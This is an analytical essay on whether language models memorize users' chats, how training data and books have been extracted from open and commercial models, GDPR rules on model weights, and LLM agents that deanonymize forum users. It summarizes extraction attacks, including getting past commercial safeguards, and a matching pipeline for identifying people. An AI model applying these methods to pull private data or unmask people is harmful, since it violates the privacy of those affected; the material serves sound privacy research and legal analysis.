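These percentages are high because the researchers chose many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. As a check, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The difference is hard to explain except by memorization.

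The pattern was much weaker in other models. OPT's developers trained it on a dataset that overlapped with the Pile, after removing duplicates. Its 66-billion-weight version memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to removing duplicates or to small differences in the data. A commercial model's size alone is therefore not enough to work out how much it has memorized.

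These experiments used models that simply continue text, not chatbots. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that the model then behind ChatGPT almost never repeated its training data when given simple continuation prompts, but they then found a prompt that made it stop behaving like a chatbot. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined for personal details, 16.9% contained memorized ones, though this rate was measured under attack and not in ordinary use.

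The researchers confirmed that ChatGPT had memorized a passage by finding it in nine terabytes of public web text. This method could not have identified a memorized private conversation, because there would have been no public copy to compare with the output. The experiment shows that ChatGPT had memorized personal details from the web, but not whether it had memorized any user's chats.

In a smaller test in the same work, the researchers prompted the chatbot with the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A sibling model, which was not conversational and which OpenAI had probably fine-tuned on different data, completed 75% when given the same prompts. The researchers concluded that both models had memorized the passages in pretraining and that fine-tuning had not removed them. A security agency's variant would probably also keep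 what the shared model memorized in pretraining, though different fine-tuning could make those passages harder to extract, or much easier.

### How much room the weights have

A model is much smaller than its training data, which limits how much it can memorize. Morris and colleagues measured this limit in bits. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better by storing them. The amount stored is the number of bits needed to write down the strings without the model, minus the number needed with the model's predictions. This amount rose as they added strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

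One modern model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each token. If that capacity were divided equally, a 1,000-token conversation would get about 2 bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions about it. The model could not hold every conversation, or even a small part of each.

Other estimates of capacity differ, but not by enough to change this conclusion. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4.

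When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual examples until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns. Given enough deduplicated text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, also got harder as the dataset grew. The researchers predict that their test would do no better than guessing on the average record once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per weight. Their example model trained on almost 1,900 tokens per weight.

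Capacity is less of a constraint in fine-tuning because the datasets are much smaller. Developers often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, without changing the original weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 bits per weight for the adapter of one model and treats this as a minimum. An adapter with 10 million weights could then store 20 million bits. If a company trained it on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, that would be 2 bits per token, about a thousand times the share in the pretraining example. The adapter would have room to memorize the conversations, but it would not necessarily do so.

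### Books, and what averages hide

Models memorize some training texts more than others. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers, including Meta, had used for training. They moved through each book in small steps, calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly, and counted the passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%.

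Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model that memorized the most, had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. But by the same measure it had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book from the first few words of the opening chapter. The three models for which they give figures had each memorized less than 0.5% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection.

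Cooper and colleagues also tested the Llama models on books published after their training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage in them reached a p of one in a quadrillion. That is so far below the 0.1% threshold that the method is very unlikely to count a good guess as memorization. It is more likely to miss memorized text. With 50-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorized about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800-token prompts the figure was nearly 80%.

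Commercial products have safeguards that downloadable models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini or Grok. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. All four companies have since released newer models, and the researchers warn against using the figures to rank the developers by risk.

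Popular novels are a poor guide to how much a model memorizes of private chats, because fans, reviewers and pirates have copied the novels all over the web. But they do show that a person can learn very little about their own data from a low average rate of memorization. A company could truthfully say that its model had memorized less than 1% of its training data, and a user would still not know whether that included her conversation.

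### One try and a million tries

Emails are more like chats than novels are. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open research models, on passages from 10,000 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. With one attempt per email, in which the model always picked the most likely next token, they recovered 1.3% of the passages from a model with 2.8 billion weights. With any number of random attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For a model with 12 billion weights, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. People quote earlier emails when they reply, so the training data probably contained many of these passages more than once.

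The number of attempts matters for a simple reason. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each try, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the passage appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, a single try will almost certainly fail to produce the passage. A million tries will produce it at least once about 63% of the time, and three million tries about 95% of the time.

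| Chance on each try | 1 try | 1,000 tries | 1 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.1% | 63% | Practically certain |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| One in a quadrillion | One in a quadrillion | One in a trillion | One in a billion |

The last row is roughly the best case for the unseen books that Cooper and colleagues tested, and a million tries don't really help there. Repeated tries make it easier to extract text that the model has memorized faintly, but they can't recover text it hasn't memorized at all. Hayes and colleagues compared Enron emails that Pythia had trained on with emails it had not. After 500,000 tries, 4.4% of the Enron passages had at least a 90% chance of having appeared, against 0.3% of the unseen ones.

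A consumer has to work within the company's limits. Someone who sent the same prompt 100 times a day for a year would make 36,500 attempts and have a 3.6% chance of seeing a passage that the model produces, on average, once in a million attempts. The company might notice the pattern and close the account long before the year ended.

An agency that runs its own copy need not have any such limit, and the cost is small. A million attempts of 50 tokens each would cost $100 at $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens, the price that Nasr and colleagues quoted for an OpenAI model in 2023.

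Someone who holds the weights may not need the million attempts. They can calculate p for a passage by running the model over it once, and they can use a more thorough search than random sampling. Cooper and colleagues note that such a search can often produce, in a single attempt, a nearly exact copy of a passage with a p of about 0.1%. But the holder needs the passage itself to calculate p, and needs a good prompt to extract it. In most of these experiments, the prompt was the text just before the passage. An agency that already had the first half of the woman's message would have less reason to look for the second.

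The agency would also be better at recognising real training data in the model's output. A consumer who happened to see one of the woman's sentences could not tell it from text the model had made up. Hayes and colleagues point out that people can often verify phone numbers and similar details by other means. A police force could check a name and address that would mean nothing to anyone else, because it has population registers, case files and the power to make inquiries.

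Which of these advantages an agency has depends on how it gets the model. An agency that downloads a model such as Llama has all of them. Under its arrangement for classified work, OpenAI could still limit or block repeated attempts. With a deployed Claude model, the agency and whoever hosts the model for it decide on any limits.

### Personal details in fine-tuning data

Consumers' chats often enter a model after pretraining, when the datasets are smaller and each record can have more influence. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorize sensitive text, cites evidence that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates than pretrained ones. It also notes that organisations training a model jointly gain no protection by sharing its weights instead of their data, because the weights carry the memorized values. The same applies to a company that gives an agency its model but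 keeps the chat logs.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal details that appear only in the inputs to fine-tuning, not in the answers the models learn to give. Fine-tuning still made the models more confident in predicting those details. This should concern developers who use people's sentences only as prompts, although training on graded replies is a different process and might have a weaker effect.

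Some other results do not fit the earlier findings. How often a detail appeared in the fine-tuning data poorly predicted whether the researchers could extract it. The extraction rate also varied among seven languages, even though the researchers had trained the models on all of them together. Before any fine-tuning, models with 8 to 12 billion weights revealed more personal details than smaller ones, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number. A model that gives a correct detail without having seen the fine-tuning data must have guessed it or learned it elsewhere, so a correct answer about a person does not prove that the model memorized that person's record.

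Averages can mislead in membership inference too. *TRAP* cites an audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues in which an attack barely beat chance across all patients but identified some individuals' data almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. Language models may behave differently, but the audit is a reason not to apply Morris and colleagues' prediction for the average record to everyone. A chatbot user who writes in a rare language or about very unusual circumstances may be easier to detect than the average user.

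### A conversation seen once

If the woman's conversation went into training once and she never posted any of it elsewhere, the company's model probably can't reproduce a long passage from it. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the models they studied rarely memorized text that developers had inserted just once, and the capacity estimates suggest the same. But those models were small, and the same researchers expected much larger ones to memorize many passages that occur only a few times.

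Text from a single conversation can also be repeated many times in training. If the woman pasted her brother's asylum statement into the chatbot and asked for ten revisions, the transcript might contain most of the statement eleven times. A developer might split a long transcript into one training example per reply, each beginning with everything said so far, so her first message would appear in every example. The developer might also train on a fine-tuning dataset several times. Removing duplicate conversations would not necessarily prevent any of this repetition.

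Her brother's risk is harder to estimate. The link between his name and an asylum claim could hurt him, but that link is a short fact, and most of these experiments looked for long strings. His name might appear in dozens of her messages, or she might only ever have written "my brother". The companies' filters for personal information may also miss a name in the middle of a family story.

A small risk to each person can still affect many people. If a company trained a model on 100 million conversations, and the model memorized a recoverable passage from one in every million, there would be 100 such passages. Both numbers are invented, and finding the real ones would require the training data, which outsiders do not have.

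None of these experiments measured how much a commercial model had memorized of its users' chats, which is the evidence the woman needs most. The detailed measurements come from open models and public datasets, and researchers tested commercial products for books and web pages because they could check those. A developer could measure memorization of chats with little computation, since it has the chats and the weights and can calculate p with a single pass over each passage. It could compare a sample of the chats it trained on with similar ones it had kept out of training, and test separately for names and other short facts. It would need to run these tests on the agency's variant as well as the consumer model, because two versions of a model can reveal very different amounts of the same memorized text.

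## Whether model weights are personal data, and for whom

If the company planned to serve only consumers when it trained on the woman's chats, purpose limitation covers the later delivery of the model to an agency only if the weights are personal data. Whether they are depends on what information someone could extract from them and, since a 2025 judgment, on who holds them.

### What makes a person identifiable

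Under Recital 26 of the GDPR's preamble, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or by another person, given objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, meaning information that relates to no identifiable person.

The words "or by another person" caused a long dispute. On one reading, information is personal data for everyone if anyone can identify the person concerned. On the other, known as relative anonymity, it can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another.

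In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, transferred Banco Popular to Banco Santander. It then invited the affected shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for it. Each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names. Some commenters complained that the SRB's privacy statement did not mention Deloitte. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

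In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument that coded data are always personal data for everybody. The coded comments in the case were personal data for the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had the key. They could be anonymous for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. A means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort, so that the risk is in reality insignificant. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as upholding the relative view, under which whether data are personal depends on who holds them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for the EU's own institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation and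 the GDPR in the same way where they follow the same principles.

The Court also limited the rule by holding that information that is impersonal on its own can become personal data when its holder makes it available to someone with the means to identify the people concerned. It is then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the holder. This limit matters more for AI models than the rule itself, because a company gains little from being unable to identify anyone if it supplies an organisation that can.

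### Whether a model contains anything about anyone

The relative view assumes that the weights hold some information about people. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that word fragments and the numerical relationships between tokens carry no information about a particular person, whereas an IP address points to a particular connection. The authority knew that attacks could make models output personal details, but it doubted that such attacks were a reasonable means of identification and noted that a correct detail might be a coincidence. It concluded that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model, and that unlawful training does not make using the model unlawful.

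This describes what happens to most conversations fairly well, but it is much less convincing for passages that a model has memorized. If a prompt reliably returns someone's phone number, it matters little to that person whether the number was stored in a table or in the weights. The argument about effort is also weaker now that researchers have extracted thousands of passages from ChatGPT for $200.

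In December 2024 the EDPB said that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, after Ireland's regulator asked for its opinion because national authorities had no common position. The exception is a model designed to output personal data from its training set, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a person's voice, which cannot be anonymous. The EDPB considered that information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection.

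The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. It did not attach a number to "insignificant". Regulators can consider the ratio of training data to weights, the filters the developer applied, and whether the developer used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a trained model. They can also consider attack tests, but withstanding one known attack does not show that a model would withstand others.

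The EDPB makes the developer responsible for proving that a model is anonymous. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the anonymization measures worked, it may find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance. This helps users, who have no way of testing the model for their own chats.

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other on whether a model's weights contain copies of the copyrighted works used to train it. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights organisation GEMA showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT output the lyrics of well-known German songs. The Munich Regional Court held that the weights contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this was a copy in the legal sense even though the model stored only numerical values. The judgment was open to appeal. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*,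 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because its weights did not store them and never had. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

The rulings differ partly because the evidence did. GEMA could show the lyrics in the model's outputs, while Getty dropped its claim about outputs before the end of the trial. Neither ruling binds a data protection regulator, and copyright law has a different test, because a court can find a copy of a song without anyone being identifiable from it. But the Munich court's reasoning undermines Hamburg's premise that numerical relationships cannot contain a text. The London ruling gives companies more support, though mainly for training material that nobody has managed to recover.

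### Three criteria for anonymous data

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July, uses the SRB judgment in a method for testing whether data are personal. An organisation can take the contextual approach and assess separately what each relevant holder could do, or take the simplified approach, which ignores differences between holders and asks whether anyone with the right information could identify somebody. The simplified approach is more cautious than the law requires, and the EDPB says that third parties cannot use it to prove conclusively that data are personal. The woman therefore could not win her case by showing that a hypothetical expert might recover her words.

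Data that meet three criteria under either approach are anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one individual.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match a record in the data with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data, meaning one about a single identifiable person that could affect their rights or interests and does not simply follow from facts about people in general.

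Failing one of the three anonymity criteria (singling out, linkability and inference) calls for further analysis but does not settle whether the data is personal. Singling out and linkability suit tables better than weights, which usually have no rows to isolate or match, although a memorized passage can behave like a record once someone has extracted it. Inference is the important criterion for AI models. The EDPB describes prompting a model with what one already knows about a person, to obtain something new, as a way of breaching it.

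To decide whether an inference comes from someone's data, the EDPB suggests comparing the model with one trained in the same way on the same data, minus anything about that person. The model relates to the person if the inference works only from the original model, while an inference that works equally well from both reflects the population at large. For example, if a model trained on the woman's chats links her brother's name to an asylum claim, and a model trained without any mention of him does not, the link comes from his data. If both models guess that a man with his name and accent might be a refugee, they are generalising, and under this criterion the guess does not make the weights his personal data, even if it is unpleasant for him.

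Training a large model twice for each person would be too expensive, so a developer would have to approximate the comparison, perhaps with chats it had kept out of training. The EDPB also accepts evidence that someone could have drawn the inference from general knowledge.

Under this method, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If an organisation does not handle the personal and anonymous parts separately, it must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data. Nobody can yet reliably separate the memorized parts of a model's weights from the rest. Researchers have extracted private contact details from commercial models, so many general-purpose models probably contain personal data about somebody. The GDPR would then apply, but the woman would still have to establish that some of the data relate to her or her brother.

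### The same weights in different hands

Suppose the company's filters removed the names from her chat, but the model can reproduce one sentence from it. According to that sentence, her brother, a dentist from Aleppo, had his asylum hearing in Chemnitz on 3 March.

| Who holds the weights | What else it has | Status of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The company, while it keeps her account and chats | The original conversation | Personal data, as the comments were for the SRB |
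| The company, after deleting them | Public sources | Possibly anonymous, until it supplies someone who can identify him |
| A ministry that translates letters | No lawful access to asylum files | Probably anonymous |
| The border police | Asylum files and powers to obtain more | Personal data |

The EDPB supports the last row. If the law gives a holder access to additional information, the EDPB counts that access as a means reasonably likely to be used. Its list of those who might identify people includes domestic law enforcement and intelligence agencies, because of their legal powers, money, computers and technical experts. It also includes foreign intelligence agencies, which the laws that restrain domestic bodies may not bind. Which of them are relevant in a given case depends on who receives the data, directly or indirectly, and an agency that buys a model receives it.

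Even if the agency has no interest in the brother, the EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. A legal prohibition carries more weight, since the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law unless there is evidence that they do not. That is why the ministry's row differs from that of the police. A contract forbidding the agency to extract training data would not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB accepts such terms only as a complement to technical measures.

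An agency's files help it identify people in a model's output, but they do not help it extract that output. If the model has retained nothing about the brother, even a complete register would not help the agency learn about him from the model. An agency with its own copy also has more freedom to make repeated extraction attempts. A company that hosts the model and acts only on the agency's instructions must judge the data from the agency's perspective too, so it cannot treat the weights as anonymous for itself if they are personal data for the agency.

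If the sentence is recoverable, then under the Court's rule on passing data on, the company transfers personal data when it delivers the weights. The compatibility test in Article 6(4) applies to that transfer, even if the company trained the model before it had any government customers.

The company's best defence is to contest the standard of proof. According to the Court, data are personal for a transfer if it "cannot be ruled out" that the recipient has reasonable means of identification. That can almost never be ruled out for an intelligence service, so a literal reading would make a great deal of harmless text personal data when it is sent to one. The company would argue that the general threshold still applies, under which data are not personal if the likelihood of identification is insignificant. The EDPB states both standards in consecutive paragraphs without explaining how they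 relate.

### Telling people who will receive their data

The SRB lost on the point that had started the case. An organisation that collects personal data from someone must tell them the recipients, or categories of recipients, at the time. The Court of Justice held that this duty depends on the organisation's position at that moment. Since the comments were personal data for the SRB when people submitted them, it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court reasoned that people should know who might receive their data when they decide whether to provide it.

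The woman's chats are personal data for the chatbot company when she types them, so it cannot excuse its failure to tell her about an agency by arguing that the agency would be unable to identify her. But in SRB, Deloitte received the comments themselves, whereas the agency receives a model trained on her chats, among many other things. If nothing about her is recoverable from the weights, the company can argue that it has passed on a product and no personal data, so the agency is not a recipient. The Court did not have to decide this point. If something is recoverable, the judgment applies fairly directly, and a notice that mentions only consumers and business partners is probably inadequate. The company could easily add a phrase such as "government and defence customers".

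The legal definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry. This exception fits a police request for one user's chats, but it is hard to apply to the supply of a general model that an agency will use for years on whatever tasks arise.

Even a company that anonymises its data has to be open about it. The EDPB expects such companies to state clearly that they will use personal data to produce something the GDPR does not cover, and to avoid words like "anonymous" if people are still identifiable. Her brother is less protected, because the Court's rule concerns data collected from the person concerned. The GDPR has a parallel duty to inform people whose data come from someone else, with an exception that the EDPB interprets narrowly, but companies often do not know that he exists.

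### Models built on unlawful training

The brother's complaint is mostly about the training itself. If the company had no lawful basis for using his asylum claim, it matters whether that breach affects everyone who later uses the model. The EDPB considered three scenarios in its 2024 opinion but did not address the rules on special categories of data or on compatible purposes.

In the first, the model retains personal data and the company that trained it also deploys it. Whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful depends on the case. If the company relies on legitimate interests, the breach counts against it. A regulator can also fine the company, restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, where proportionate.

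The second scenario is closest to a government sale, because a different organisation deploys the model. The EDPB holds each organisation responsible for its own processing. The deployer has to make an appropriate check that the developer did not process personal data unlawfully to build the model. It should consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough where deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The border police, who could identify the brother, would therefore have to check more thoroughly than the ministry.

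A buyer can read published decisions and ask for documents, but it cannot inspect the developer's chat logs. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, and the EDPB treats that declaration as relevant but not conclusive. Regulators must also consider filters and access limits that the deployer cannot get around, but an agency that runs its own copy of the weights may have no such controls.

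If the developer erases someone's data, it may also have to notify the deployer. Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model after deploying it in a classified system, so the agency would have to decide whether to replace its copy or keep using the one it has. Most of this scenario assumes that the GDPR applies to the deployer, which is true of the ministry but not of most police and intelligence work.

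In the third scenario, the company trains the model unlawfully but anonymises it before deployment. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect that operation. The deployer must still comply with the GDPR for any new personal data, such as the letters that the ministry translates. Critics could fairly call this a way to launder unlawfully used data. The EDPB answers that regulators can still punish the training and that a mere assertion of anonymity is not enough. National law may be stricter. For example, Italy's data protection code bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

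The EDPB wrote this before the SRB judgment and treated a model as either anonymous or not. If anonymity depends on the holder, the same weights can fall under the third scenario for the ministry and the second for the border police. The police would then have to consider how the company trained the model before using it, but the ministry would not.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person with the means reasonably likely to be available to it. This largely follows the SRB judgment. But the Commission also proposed that information would not become personal data for an organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the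 person, which would reverse the Court's limit on passing data on.

The member states rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported in February 2026 that a leaked compromise text had dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced a negotiating position on 21 October that keeps the existing definition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council instead added standards for pseudonymisation. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had warned that the Commission's wording would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Supporters of the change consider the current scope excessive. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) accuses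 regulators of making the GDPR a "law of everything".

Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its position. The campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules in its *Ranking*, so the definition could still change. If the Commission's wording returned, the brother's details in the weights could be personal data for the border police but anonymous for the company that sold them the model, if the company could no longer identify him. The company would then not need to ask whether delivering the model was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected his sister's chats.

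## What a model learns beyond stored records

Suppose the model holds no recoverable information about the woman, her brother or anyone else in the training data, so the GDPR does not cover the weights. An opponent of the transfer can then rely only on the broad claim in premise 2, that the company gained something from the data, and needs a reason why that gain should be used only for the purpose the data was collected for.

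### Purpose limitation for models

*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the most developed account of what a model learns beyond stored records. In its main example, a university hospital records psychiatric patients who have volunteered for research and trains a model that detects depression from the sound of a voice. Both the recordings and the model are anonymous. No rule limits the model itself to the hospital's purpose, so an insurer can buy it and run it on hotline calls to assess applicants. The GDPR covers the assessment of each caller, but a caller who refuses consent will probably not get a policy.

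The first of their four premises is that training a model on facts about some people makes it possible to estimate the same facts about anyone. The patients' decision to volunteer for the study affected the privacy of the callers, who took no part in it. In heise online's interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier concludes that individual consent is the wrong instrument because each volunteer unknowingly decides for the whole community.

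The second premise is that such a capability gives its holder power over other people before anyone uses it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier regard the mere existence of a trained model as a risk, which grows as public control over its possible uses shrinks.

The third premise is about trust. Patients who agreed to help psychiatry did not expect to help an insurer. The GDPR protects people's reasonable expectations about their data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier extend this protection to models that no longer contain personal data.

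The last premise is that existing law leaves a gap. Purpose limitation stops applying once data is anonymised, and the EU's AI Act focuses on a system's purpose when it reaches the market, not on the sale of a model for a new use. This criticism of the Act was first made before its text was final and was repeated in a June 2025 talk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025).

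One proposal is that the law should allow companies to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone who trains a model on somebody else's data, even anonymous data, would have to find out why the first organisation collected it and keep to that purpose. The developer would set the model's purposes before training and assess its other possible uses, including unintended ones. If any possible use is high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority.

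The purposes would then bind everyone who modifies, republishes or uses the model. The authority could also stop a developer from publishing the weights of a risky model and require hosted access instead, where outsiders use the model through the developer's servers and the developer can refuse some of them.

The legal basis is risk prevention law, under which the state may restrict a dangerous activity before it has harmed anyone. The restriction must be proportionate, so the case for it is stronger when the possible harm is more serious. Mühlhoff describes the aim as democratic control over where and how people may use AI capabilities in *New preprint*, a summary of the pair's earlier paper. Because risk prevention law does not depend on people's rights over their own data, the proposal can cover anonymous models.

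Ruschemeier told heise online that there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymised data as such, because one cannot generally infer harm from it. This counts against the rule on datasets. The objection does not apply to the rule on models if a particular model is dangerous, as a depression detector plainly is when an insurer uses it. But it is harder to infer harm from a model that writes letters and could, among thousands of other things, help to profile people.

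The premises also support different rules. If the insurer had paid actors to imitate depressed speech and told them what the recordings were for, a working model would harm callers just as much, even though it complied with purpose limitation for models. The premises about capability and power therefore support limits on harmful uses, wherever the training data came from. Only the premise about trust makes the original purpose matter, and it is much stronger for psychiatric patients than for people who left on a setting that lets a company improve its chatbot.

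### Insulating military systems

Khlaaf and colleagues apply a similar argument to military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Companies collect personal data to place advertisements and answer searches, and the same data is useful for watching and finding people. A 2024 US executive order restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", but it did not cover models trained on that data. Khlaaf and colleagues object that a buyer could obtain the insights from such a model without the records. They want restrictions on personal data extended to models, and they suggest that governments assess whether armed forces could develop models without building on commercial ones.

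Much of their case depends on attacks that recover training data, so it is weaker if no data can be recovered. That would leave their claim about insights, for which they offer less evidence. In one of their examples, somebody used face recognition to find web pages about strangers, and a language model worked out their names and jobs from the pages. Because the personal facts came from the pages, the example would work even with a model that had never trained on consumers' data.

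Insulation might not help the woman in Germany either. An agency that built its own model would still need a great deal of everyday German, and might buy it. Khlaaf and colleagues recognise the danger that a government could train on brokers' data that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. They suggest limiting the purposes for which companies may share personal data for intelligence work, which would address the broker's sale but not the sale of a commercial model.

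### What models infer about strangers

The premise about capability is partly empirical, and researchers have tested how much general-purpose models can infer about people from text supplied at the time of use. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. They read the profiles and labelled eight attributes where they could: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for the same attributes.

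*Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4, the best model at inferring personal details from users' comments, agreed with the human labels 84.6% of the time. With three guesses, the figure rose to about 95%. The models worked about 240 times faster than the human labellers, at a hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 deduced that one user lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, an unusual turn that drivers make there. Running the comments through commercial anonymisation tools first did not prevent such inferences, because the tools left slang and other indirect clues in place.

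The headline figure needs some caution because the labels were the researchers' own judgements, which the users had not confirmed. The score therefore measures agreement with careful human readers. More than a quarter of the labels concerned sex, which a guess gets right about half the time. However, the models had only the text, while the researchers could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web for the hardest cases. A separate check found that the models had memorized almost none of the text, apart from a few common links and quotations.

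Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify individual writers, which goes further than inferring, for example, that a writer is a nurse in Melbourne. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of their posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

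The researchers also tested the agent on people who had not linked to their own identities. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Of the 33 who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly. An earlier attempt, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), had identified six of 24. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so they are not certain.

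For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a fixed procedure in which a model summarises each person's posts, a search ranks the most similar candidates, and a stronger model compares the best ones and gives a confidence rating. When matching 987 LinkedIn profiles with a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the procedure found 45.1% of the right accounts, and 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. People who said more were easier to find. In a test that used only film discussions on Reddit, the procedure matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

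These tests probably overstate how often the method would succeed against people who try to hide. Anyone who links an account to LinkedIn is not very concerned about anonymity. The tests also mostly assumed that every person had a match in the pool. An agency searching a whole forum for a few suspects would be in a different position, which the researchers describe with a formula:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

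Precision is the share of the system's proposed matches that are correct, and π is the share of people who have a match in the pool. Among people with a match, the system matches a share T correctly and a share W wrongly. Among people without one, it links a share F to somebody anyway. If T is 50%, W is 3%, F is 5% and everyone has a match, precision is 94%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, precision falls to about 9%.

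A system can reduce such errors by answering only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision. That would require it to wrongly link only about one person in a million, but they tested it on only 5,000 people without a match. The 9% figure therefore depends on a guess about rare errors, and a border police force would be unwise to rely on it.

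Together the experiments support the premise that models can reveal things about people who were never in the training data. They do not establish that models learned to do this from consumers' chats. GPT-4 could have learned about hook turns from an encyclopedia or a driving manual. The researchers used finished commercial models, and nobody retrained one without its chats to compare the results. Lermen and colleagues found that a model identified more people when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that much of this ability comes from general reasoning.

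### Four test cases

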